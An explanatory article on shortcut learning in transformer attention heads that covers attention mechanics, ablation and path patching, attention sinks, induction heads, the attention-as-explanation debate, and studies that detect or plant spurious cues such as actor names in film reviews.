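# Shortcut learning in the attention patterns of transformers

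## What an attention shortcut is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. Training adjusts the heads, along with the rest of the network, to make the model's predictions fit the data. This process doesn't require a head to pick out the information a person would use. If one actor's name appears mostly in favourable film reviews, a head that finds the name will help the model predict "positive", and training will tend to strengthen that head.

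An attention shortcut is an attention pattern that helps a transformer make predictions by picking out a feature that correlates with the answer in the training data but does not determine the answer in the task. The idea combines research on shortcut learning, which studies the unintended rules that neural networks learn from data, with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, component by component, what a trained network computes.

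### Inside one attention head

Much of the later work describes heads in the terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every head and layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. When only two answers matter, such as "positive" and "negative", the relevant measure is the logit difference, which is one answer's score minus the other's.

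A head works with three vectors, each of which it computes from the residual stream by multiplying with a learned matrix. Loosely, the query is a search term, the key is a label to match against it, and the value is the content to copy. For a given receiving position, the steps are these:

1. The head takes the dot product of the receiving position's query with the key of each position it may draw on. The result is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing it by the square root of the number of dimensions gives a score.
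2. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. The head multiplies each position's value by its weight and sums the results.
4. A last matrix, the output matrix, converts the sum into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the receiving position.

In the language models most relevant to this report, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This restriction determines the answer in two of the hard cases below.

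An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves and what effect that has. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs the QK and OV circuits, and they justify the split with a thought experiment about simplified models that contain only attention layers. If you run such a model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This is because the first run already determined where each head attends.

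### A toy head

Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the three-token review "Marlowe was dull", where Marlowe is an invented actor, and the head's scores at the last position are 3, 1 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, which sum to 25.5, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A two-point lead in score gives "Marlowe" more than seven times the weight of either other token.

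The effect on the answer depends on the values. Suppose that, copied at full weight, the value of "Marlowe" would raise the logit difference (positive minus negative) by 2, the value of "was" would not change it, and the value of "dull" would lower it by 1.

| Token | Score | Weight | Shift at full weight | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | 3 | 0.79 | +2 | +1.57 |
| was | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
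| dull | 1 | 0.11 | −1 | −0.11 |

The head adds about 1.47 to the logit difference. If nothing else in the model affected the two labels' logits, the probability of "positive" would be 81%, even though the review's only opinion is "dull".

If the scores stay the same and only the value of "Marlowe" changes, so that at full weight it shifts the logit difference by 0.01, its contribution drops to 0.008. The head's total becomes about −0.10, and the probability of "positive" falls to 48%. The attention pattern is the same in both versions, so someone who inspected only the pattern would see that the head attends mostly to an actor's name but could not tell whether the name mattered.

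Real models show the same gap. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) defines a token's contribution to an attention layer's output as the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output, which is negative when the two point in opposing directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution for tokens after the first, and weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83%. For the first token, attention weight explained 8%. However, this measure compares a token with the layer's output, and a token can dominate that output without moving the model towards either of two particular answers.

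### Shortcut learning

The general notion of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They classify the decision rules a network can learn by the kinds of data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails on data built differently (out-of-distribution data), while the intended rule works on all three.

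"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to go by location. Going by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would have fit the training pictures equally well. People expect the network to go by shape, but nothing in the training data favors that rule over the other two.

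Writers use the word "shortcut" for different things. Geirhos and colleagues use it for the rule a model learns, and they call the regularity in the data a "shortcut opportunity". In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) use it for the regularity itself, a statistical pattern in the training data that does not reflect the task. To keep the two apart, it helps to call the feature in the data a cue and use "shortcut" only for what the model does with it.

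### Four conditions

Carried over to attention, the idea comes to four conditions. A head's attention pattern is an attention shortcut when:

1. the head selects a cue, so that its weights depend on the presence or the position of some feature of the input;
2. the cue predicts the answer in the training data;
3. the task does not make the cue the answer, so that inputs are possible in which the two disagree;
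4. the head's output causally affects the prediction.

Attention patterns help test the first condition, and counts over the training data help test the second when that data is available. No measurement can settle the third, because someone has to specify the task. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Testing the fourth requires intervening on the model, which researchers do in two main ways.

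Ablation means removing a component and measuring what changes. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) remove a head by setting its part of the output matrix to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. Patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained a classifier on reviews with planted actor names, describe patching as three runs: the original text, the text with the cue swapped for something neutral, and the original text again with selected activations copied in from the second run. If the logit difference changes in the third run, those activations carried some of the cue's effect.

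Removing a head to test whether it serves a shortcut can mislead in two ways. First, performance may drop even if the head's output doesn't matter to the task. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Overthinking the Truth* that if a head's usual output is far from zero, zeroing it puts the model in a state it never meets in normal use, which may be enough to hurt performance. They suggest substituting the head's average output instead. Second, a head may serve a shortcut even though the answer survives its removal, because other heads do the same work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested how well a model copies a repeated block of random tokens, and found that the five heads that visibly do the copying accounted for only 60.8% of the benefit. Removing those five along with other heads that had almost no effect individually eliminated virtually all of it.

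Theoretical work on automata (machines that update a state one symbol at a time) often uses "shortcut" differently, to mean a shallow algorithm that replaces a step-by-step computation. Suppose a text lists presses of a light switch and asks whether the light is on. The step-by-step method flips a state at each press. A transformer could in principle have one head spread its attention evenly over the list, which gives the share of entries that are presses, and let later layers work out whether the total is odd. This skips the intermediate states but gives the right answer, based on what the task asks. Such an algorithm can still fail on lists longer than any in training. It is an attention shortcut under the four conditions only if it also relies on a cue that can stop matching the answer.

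### A head that attends to "not"

Suppose a head in a sentiment classifier attends to the word "not", reviews containing "not" lean negative in the training data, and ablating the head changes predictions. The head then meets three of the conditions for a shortcut. It is harder to say whether it meets the condition that the word be irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion. Unlike an actor's name, "not" does bear on that opinion, but only in combination with other words, since "not good" and "not bad" express opposite opinions.

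Geirhos and colleagues discuss a close parallel in vision, where standard image networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of animals, but the networks go wrong by relying on it alone and leaving out shape.

Whether attention to "not" is a shortcut depends on what the head moves and to which position. When no position can attend to later ones, the vector at "not" contains nothing about the word that follows. A head at the end of the review that attends to "not" therefore copies the same value from "not good" as from "not bad", and only the attention weight can differ. If the weight is also about the same, the head is using a shortcut, because it pushes towards "negative" based on the word "not" alone. A head at the position of "bad" that attends to the "not" before it can instead combine the two words there, and later heads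 can move the result to later positions. One could test for the shortcut by swapping "good" for "bad" after "not" and seeing whether the head's effect on the logit difference changes sign.

### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their attention to a token that carries almost no information, usually the first in the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker that opens the text. A common explanation, reviewed in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that softmax makes the weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the surplus has to go somewhere harmless.

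Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is the smallest of those they plotted, so the head adds very little. This matches the second version of the toy head, which puts a high weight on a value that hardly matters. Small values at the sink seem to be general. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found them to be 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value in the same head.

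On a plot of attention weights, a sink looks like an extreme positional shortcut, one that picks a token by its position regardless of what the token is. It would not count as a shortcut under the fourth condition if it did nothing, but the evidence on that is mixed. Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that removing those with the most first-token attention barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that heads with similar sink scores can have opposite effects when removed. And when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sink's value vector towards zero across most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's text predictions got steadily worse. They attribute this to the sink's value vector pointing slightly against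 those of other tokens, which cancels the noise that many small attention weights add up to. These findings are compatible, because a model can do without a single sink head and still need the sinks as a group, but they rule out the claim that sinks have no effect.

The answer is firmer for the second condition. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every text opens with the same marker, the vector at that position is the same for every text and cannot predict which answer is right. Su and colleagues similarly describe the sink's contribution as a nearly fixed bias, and cite an experiment in which a GPT-2 model trained with an explicit bias of this kind developed no sink.

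Attention to the marker is therefore not a shortcut, but a head that puts 80% of its weight there can still use a shortcut through the other 20% if the value vectors at those positions are large. If texts begin with an ordinary word that happens to correlate with the answer, attention to the first position may itself be a shortcut.

### An induction head that copies a wrong answer

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came after it, and raises that token's score. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, and the later head uses that information to find the match. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including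 pairs that never occurred together in training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences when all their induction heads were zeroed, while zeroing as many other heads at random had little effect. Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads do most of a model's learning from its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes more of this learning to function-vector heads, a mostly separate set.

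Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts in which the example labels had been swapped consistently, so that vegetables, for example, were labelled "sport". When the next item was "beet", some attention heads in late layers attended to the "sport" labels after earlier vegetables and made the model more likely to answer "sport". The researchers zeroed the five heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, that did this most strongly on one toy dataset. Across 14 other datasets, this shrank the accuracy gap between correctly and incorrectly labelled prompts by 38.9% on average, with only a small loss of accuracy on the correctly labelled ones. Zeroing five random heads made little difference.

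These heads select a cue and affect the output. The cue is also a good predictor in ordinary text, where what followed a word before often follows it again. Whether the heads are shortcuts depends on the third condition, and whether they meet it depends on the task. If the task is to sort vegetables from sports, the earlier label does not determine the answer, so copying it is a shortcut. Copying is correct when the task is to continue the document, because after three vegetables have been labeled "sport", the next one probably will be too.

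Pretraining rewards a language model for continuing documents, so by that objective alone, almost any cue that keeps predicting the next token is legitimate. A claim that a pretrained model contains an attention shortcut therefore always assumes some narrower task, and whoever makes the claim ought to name that task.

### A cue that never fails

Suppose every picture the star-and-moon network receives, in training, testing and use, keeps the original layout. Relying on location then never produces an error. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fails out-of-distribution tests, so one could object that a rule nobody will ever see fail is a solution rather than a shortcut.

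The third condition requires only that a disagreement be possible. A star in a moon's corner is easy to draw, so the location rule is a shortcut even if nobody draws one. It is harmless as long as the layout holds, and accuracy on the usual data will not reveal it. By contrast, if the task is to report the first word of a sentence, no input could separate the cue from the answer, so a head that picks out the first position is doing what the task requires.

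When a cue never fails in training, a rule based on it fits the data as well as the intended rule does. Likewise, if a model has to copy a token and can find it by either its position or its content, both methods fit the data equally well. Which attention pattern the model learns then depends on factors other than the data, such as the starting weights, the training procedure and the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut in the star-and-moon case, because its architecture applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

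## Looking for shortcuts in models already trained

One can look for a shortcut in a trained model by reading its attention weights, editing its input, or removing parts of the model. Reading the weights is the easiest method but gives the weakest evidence. Researchers have argued for years about how well attention maps explain a model's predictions.

### Ranking words by attention

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used attention to search for shortcuts in BERT without specifying them in advance. BERT is an early transformer in which every position can attend to every other. It classifies a text using the final vector at a special marker, so they recorded how much attention the marker gave each word in the last layer, averaged over the heads. They multiplied each weight by the model's confidence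 in its predicted label, added a minus sign if that label was "negative", and averaged the results over all the texts. Because a rare word can score high by chance, they subtracted a penalty of λ / log(1 + *c*) from the logarithm of the normalised score, where *c* is the word's count and λ sets the penalty's strength.

On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the top of this ranking included "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating", which a sentiment classifier ought to use. The researchers took two further steps to separate such words from shortcuts. They first looked for words that ranked high on one dataset and low on another, such as "Spielberg", which should matter for films but not for restaurants. They then swapped the remaining words for near-synonyms and kept those whose replacement changed the model's accuracy most. For example, changing "bread" to "loaf" in a complaint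 about a kitchen product flipped the prediction from negative to positive. Finally, three crowd workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that were shortcuts by this standard.

| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
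| Amazon (kitchen goods) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen figures start high because the ranking already contained many product words, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". On film reviews, nearly all the improvement came from the synonym test, which changes the input. The first step didn't require attention either. Integrated Gradients, which scores words without using attention weights, gave 34% on SST-2 and 60% on Yelp after all three steps.

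The method also can't identify individual heads, because it averages over all of them. By the last layer, the vector at each word also contains information from the words around it, so attention to the position of "Spielberg" isn't necessarily attention to the name.

One case provides better evidence that the model used the words. Wang and colleagues took a set of biographies of surgeons and physicians that other researchers had deliberately skewed so that gender predicted the job. Six of the top ten words were gendered pronouns or titles. Masking the shortcut words and retraining cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.48 points to 0.86, but mostly because accuracy on women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. The classifier had evidently relied on those words, and the remaining text did not predict the job as well.

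Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put the cue in the prompt instead of the training data. They gave four labelled examples to GPT-2 and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. They added a trigger, either a common word or a neutral sentence, to the end of the examples with one particular label. The test texts had the other label but ended with the same trigger. With the word trigger, GPT-2 large's accuracy fell from 63% to 22% on one set of film reviews, far below chance. With the sentence trigger, OPT-13B's accuracy fell from 96% to 62% on SST-2. When the trigger appeared in the examples but not in the test text, accuracy changed by at most about six points.

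Tang and colleagues then reported that the models gave a lot of "attention" to the triggers. They measured this by masking each prompt token in turn and recording the change in performance, following a method called LIME, rather than by reading attention weights. This is better evidence that the trigger matters than an attention map would be, but it doesn't show which heads detect the trigger. They also concluded that larger models rely more on triggers, but their results are mixed. The smallest GPT-2 scored about 50% to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose, and on product reviews the sentence trigger hurt the largest OPT model least.

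### Recency in GPT-2

If a head attends by position, its attention should depend on distance regardless of what the tokens are. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured this with a technique from research on human memory. They trained their own GPT-2 models and gave them the 500 most common tokens in random order, then the same sequence again. For each token in the second half, they recorded how strongly each head attended to positions at various distances from that token's first occurrence. Averaging over ten random orders reduced the influence of meaning.

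After training, most heads favoured late positions (recency), early positions (primacy), the neighbours of the first occurrence (contiguity), or a mixture of these. In models trained on Wikipedia text, heads near the input typically showed recency and primacy, while those near the output typically showed recency and contiguity.

The researchers then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, about 5% of the total. They showed the model 500 random tokens and then repeated one from the middle of the list. An intact model strongly favoured the token that had followed it in the list. Without the ablated heads, that preference disappeared. Ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on larger samples of web text.

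This is good causal evidence about contiguity, but no ablation isolated recency or primacy. A preference for recent tokens also counts as a shortcut only once someone identifies a task in which relying on them can give the wrong answer.

Another of the study's experiments found that attention patterns can differ between models that predict text about equally well, which is a reason to be careful with patterns in general. Mistry and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2 small, multiplying the vectors that encode position by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The number of induction heads ranged from 6 to 25, and with a multiplier of 0 these heads had no recency slope. Yet perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 19.7 or 19.8 in every version.

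### Does attention explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They mainly tested BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text in both directions) with one layer of attention on top. The tasks included classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither).

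For the first test, they compared the weights with how sensitive the output was to each word while the weights stayed fixed, and with how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the sensitivity measure, τ averaged about 0.4 on SST-2's parent dataset and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. For the second test, they shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the learned weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

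This can happen when the values at two positions have the same effect on the output. If each would lower the logit difference by 2 at full weight, then weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give −2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A BiLSTM makes such cases more likely, because the vector at "was" already contains information about nearby words like "waste". This would also explain why Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement, with τ between 0.65 and 0.7 on film reviews, in a simpler model that doesn't mix words before the attention layer. They didn't test transformers, but transformers mix words from the first layer on, so they should have the same problem.

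Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. A model computes its weights for every text by the same learned rule, so weights chosen for a single review may be ones that no trained model would produce. As a harder test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They also compared learned weights with uniform ones and found that attention added little on three of the classification tasks, so those tasks are poorly suited to studying what attention explains.

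Their objection is a good one, but it only removes an argument against attention maps and doesn't show that a heavily weighted word caused the prediction. Later attempts at the harder test suggest that the answer varies by task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method produced very different attention for classification but not for question answering and inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that even a success is hard to interpret, because the second model may have found another valid reason for the same answer. For example, a bad review often contains several damning words, and a model could rely on any of them.

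Only an intervention on a model can show whether it relies on a shortcut. Even if a second model could reach the same predictions by attending elsewhere, that wouldn't settle what the first model relies on.

### One task, many attention patterns

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked what attention must look like in a model that solves a task. They chose Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]". To work out which closing bracket can come next, a person would track the open brackets and look at the most recent unmatched one. One might expect an attention head to attend to that bracket.

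Their proof concerns transformers with two layers, in which the first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a string whose next closing bracket depends on an earlier open one, and insert many copies of a matched pair such as "()". The correct continuation stays the same.
2. Each inserted pair adds the same vector to the second layer's attention output, before the network rescales that output to a fixed length.
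3. If this vector isn't zero, it dominates as the number of pairs grows, and the information about the unmatched bracket gets lost.
4. A model that predicts optimally at every length must therefore make the contributions of the two brackets in a pair cancel out.

This leads to what Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. The attention score of an open bracket minus that of its matching closing bracket must be the same, whichever closing bracket attends to them. Under some technical assumptions, the condition is necessary, and it is also sufficient if the layers after the attention step are suitable.

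The balance condition limits differences between scores but still allows many attention patterns. Uniform attention satisfies it because every difference is zero. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer model with uniform attention can generate the language at any length, and the uniform-attention models they trained were over 99% accurate.

Training might still tend to produce the pattern a person would expect, so the researchers also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head each, from 40 random starting points. All were at least 97% accurate on strings like the training strings. To compare two models, the researchers added up the squared differences between their attention patterns on the same 16-bracket string. The average was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for patterns made of random numbers. When they restricted the first layer as in the proof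 and used one particular encoding, the average fell to 0.24, so training can produce similar patterns if the architecture allows few alternatives.

The absence of an expected attention pattern is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, because a head that spreads its attention evenly may be part of a correct method. Inspecting the weights has similar limits, since Wen and colleagues also prove that two models can share a given weight matrix and still compute different functions. But these results concern components inspected in isolation, and the researchers say the results don't conflict with work that traces a whole circuit in a particular model.

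The degree to which a model violated the balance condition did help predict failure. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, models with larger violations tended to do worse, and a training penalty that reduced the violations improved accuracy. But measuring the violation requires combining attention scores with value vectors, so nobody could read it off an attention map.

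### Editing the text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for shortcuts by removing a cue from the text and watching the prediction. Their main experiment uses MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference in which each example has a premise and a hypothesis. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on it. Their method has five steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. This produced 625 candidates.
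2. **Repair and merge.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each rule's output with its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After the merging of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
3. **Count.** The program runs the rules on 5,000 examples and looks for associations with a label. An association has to appear in one part of the data and again in the part held back. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring rules.
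4. **Screen the model.** Some examples contain the pattern but don't have the label it usually accompanies. If the model predicts that label there more often than on examples without the pattern, the rule goes forward.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o removes the pattern with as small a change as it can while trying to keep the correct answer the same. The rule confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer. A pattern counts as used if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

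BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same result in all three training runs. The table shows a selection. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average drop, BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
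| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as a case where the model didn't use a strong association in the data. The RoBERTa results support that general point, but the last row is a weak example of it. The test had only 27 distinct examples. The average drop was close to the one for negation, which passed with 421 examples, so it's safer to call this pattern undecided.

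The edits are imperfect. A human reviewer checked 100 that the system had accepted, half from MNLI and half from a dataset of online comments. The original label was still correct in 94, and the pattern was gone in 98. On MNLI the label was still correct in 45 of the 50, and the five failures were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely". Such failures could account for some of the smaller effects. If one edit in ten changed the correct label, and the model rightly lowered the original label's probability by 50 points in those cases, the average would drop by 5 points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same edits barely changed RoBERTa's predictions for three of the patterns that BERT used.

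The evidence is strongest for word overlap, which has the largest effect and passes an out-of-distribution test. BERT scored about 52% on HANS, a set of examples in which overlapping words often mislead. It scored 65% after the researchers used their rules to rebalance its training.

On sentiment, the method found that BERT used none of the five patterns tested on SST-2 and none of the eight tested on IMDB film reviews. Those patterns were lists of opinion words such as "great" and "awful", so the result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, whose suspected shortcuts on SST-2 included "recycled" and "sitcom".

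When detecting toxicity in online comments, both models used all ten patterns. Six involved words for religious, racial or sexual identity, and removing such words lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 points. The largest drop, about 66 points, came from removing insults like "idiot". The edits cannot show whether an insult is only a cue for toxicity or part of what toxicity means, because that depends on the task. These figures overstate the effect of single patterns, because the edits removed several at once when they occurred together.

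UNMASK can only find patterns that someone could write as a rule, which leaves out topic and much of style. It also doesn't use the model's internals, so it can show that BERT relies on word overlap, but not whether one head, many heads or some other part of the network is responsible.

### A head that attends to marks on X-rays

A vision study compared editing a suspected cue with removing the head that attends to it, which the language studies above did not do. Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of a chest X-ray, and a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a head that attends to these marks. They used ViT-Base/16, a transformer that cuts an image into 196 square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

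On the first X-ray they examined, one of the model's 144 heads, which they call L8H10, gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch with text in the corner. No other head gave any patch more than 12.4%. They then called an image "spurious" if the head's average attention to the top-left corner was more than twice its average attention to the central lung area. This was true of 123 of 200 X-rays, and of 158 of 200 in a second collection. They also found similar heads in two other vision transformers.

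Some of the main numbers are less impressive than they look. The average ratio was 57.5 in the spurious group and 0.77 in the rest, but the researchers had used that ratio to form the groups. Attention per corner patch in the spurious images was 0.0164, only about three times what uniform attention would give, so the ratio is high largely because the lungs received so little attention.

The researchers then edited the images, first covering the corner with plain grey. This increased the head's attention to the corner, apparently because the grey square stood out, so they used software to fill the area with realistic tissue texture instead. Attention to the corner then fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the spurious group and stayed about the same in the others. The head therefore responds to something about the marked area, which may well be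 contrast rather than text, since it also responded to the grey square.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed attention head L8H10 from a classifier that others had fine-tuned on X-rays. The predicted diagnosis changed in 10 of 200 images, and no more often in spurious images (4.9%) than in the rest (5.2%). A second classifier also showed no difference between the groups. Removing two more heads along with L8H10 doubled the number of changes, but the diagnosis still changed no more often in spurious images (9.8%) than in the rest (11.7%).

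The researchers conclude that the network stores the information from the marks redundantly, so that other heads take over when these are removed. That does happen in transformers, but the results would look the same if the head had no special influence on the diagnosis. Removing three heads doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers chose the other two heads because their attention was relatively focused, and didn't show that they attend to the marks. A more direct test would be to edit out the marks and see whether the diagnosis changes, but the study reports only how the edits changed attention. L8H10 clearly responds to something in the corner, but without evidence that it affects the diagnosis, it doesn't qualify as an attention shortcut.

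### When a model learned a pattern, and from which data

Muhumuza and Kalenzi first found the attention head L8H10 in a model trained only on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs. Fine-tuning all the layers on X-rays then raised the number of spurious images from 123 to 125. They suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the head's attention to hospital marks because the marks help predict disease. A change of two images is no evidence for that, and the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The head more likely already responded to sharp contrast and kept doing so. They could tell that the behaviour came before the X-ray training only because they had the earlier version of the model. Someone with only the finished X-ray classifier would probably assume that the head had learned to look for hospital marks from hospital images.

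Copies of a model saved during training can show more precisely when a pattern appeared. Mistry and colleagues had such copies of their GPT-2 models. In the model trained on Wikipedia text, the number of heads that met their criterion for induction heads rose from 3 to 19 between steps 500 and 1,000. This increase can't be detected from the final model alone, and even the saved copies don't show which texts caused it.

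Working backwards from an attention pattern to the training data is even harder. Wen and colleagues trained models on the same kind of bracket strings, but the models' attention patterns differed almost as much as random ones. BERT and RoBERTa both trained on MNLI, but only BERT came to use three of the patterns that UNMASK found in that dataset. How often those patterns occur in MNLI can't explain the difference, because both models trained on the same data. The difference must have another source, such as their earlier training on general text or the settings used for fine-tuning.

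*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends testing any explanation method on models that are guaranteed to use a known feature before trusting it on a real model. The same approach helps in studying where a shortcut comes from, because a researcher who put the cue into the training data knows its source.

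## Planting a shortcut in a language model and tracing it

Eshuijs and colleagues ran this kind of controlled test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They planted actors' names as cues in film reviews, trained the model to classify the reviews as positive or negative, and traced how a name influenced the predicted label. They had chosen which name went with which label, so they knew what a tracing method should find.

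### Actor names in film reviews

Their dataset, ActorCorr, contains 24,862 training reviews, a small share of which name one of two actors. The "good" actor goes with positive reviews and the "bad" actor with negative ones. To test whether the model relied on the names, the researchers put them in reviews of the opposite kind, such as the good actor's name in a negative review. Accuracy fell by 33 points on average, a large effect for a word with no bearing on the reviewer's opinion.

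The researchers varied how often the names appeared, using 0.1% (about 25), 0.3% (72) and 1% (about 249) of the 24,862 training reviews. (The paper gives the middle figure as "0.03% (72 reviews)", but 72 of 24,862 is 0.29%.) Cues this rare are hard to notice from ordinary test results. If a name appears in 1% of the test reviews and still goes with its usual label, relying on it does not lower accuracy.

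They also varied the cue's purity, which is how reliably a name goes with its label. In one version, the name matched its label only 80% of the time. An ideal classifier might treat the name and the rest of the text as independent evidence. If the text alone makes "negative" nine times as likely as "positive", and an 80% pure name makes "positive" four times as likely as "negative", the combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour of "negative", or about 69%, so the classifier follows the text. If the name has never failed in training, the classifier has no basis in the data for following the text instead, however negative the text is. A model that follows such a name uses the training data efficiently, even though it gets the task wrong.

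### Path patching

Swapping one name for another shows whether the name matters, but not which parts of the model carry its influence. For that, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a technique from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In its simplest form, it tests whether one head affects the output directly, and it takes three runs of the model, or forward passes:

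1. Run the model on the original review, which contains the planted name, and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name in place of the planted one, and save the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original review once more. Give the head under test its output from the second run and hold all other heads to their outputs from the first. Then read off the logit difference.

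As with ordinary patching, a change from the first run to the third means the head carried some of the name's influence. The two names should have the same number of tokens so that positions in the two texts correspond.

Unlike ordinary patching, path patching holds the other heads fixed. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1 directly, and by another 2 through a later head that reads its output. Ordinary patching would measure an effect of 3 for the first head. Path patching would measure an effect of 1, because the later head's output stays fixed.

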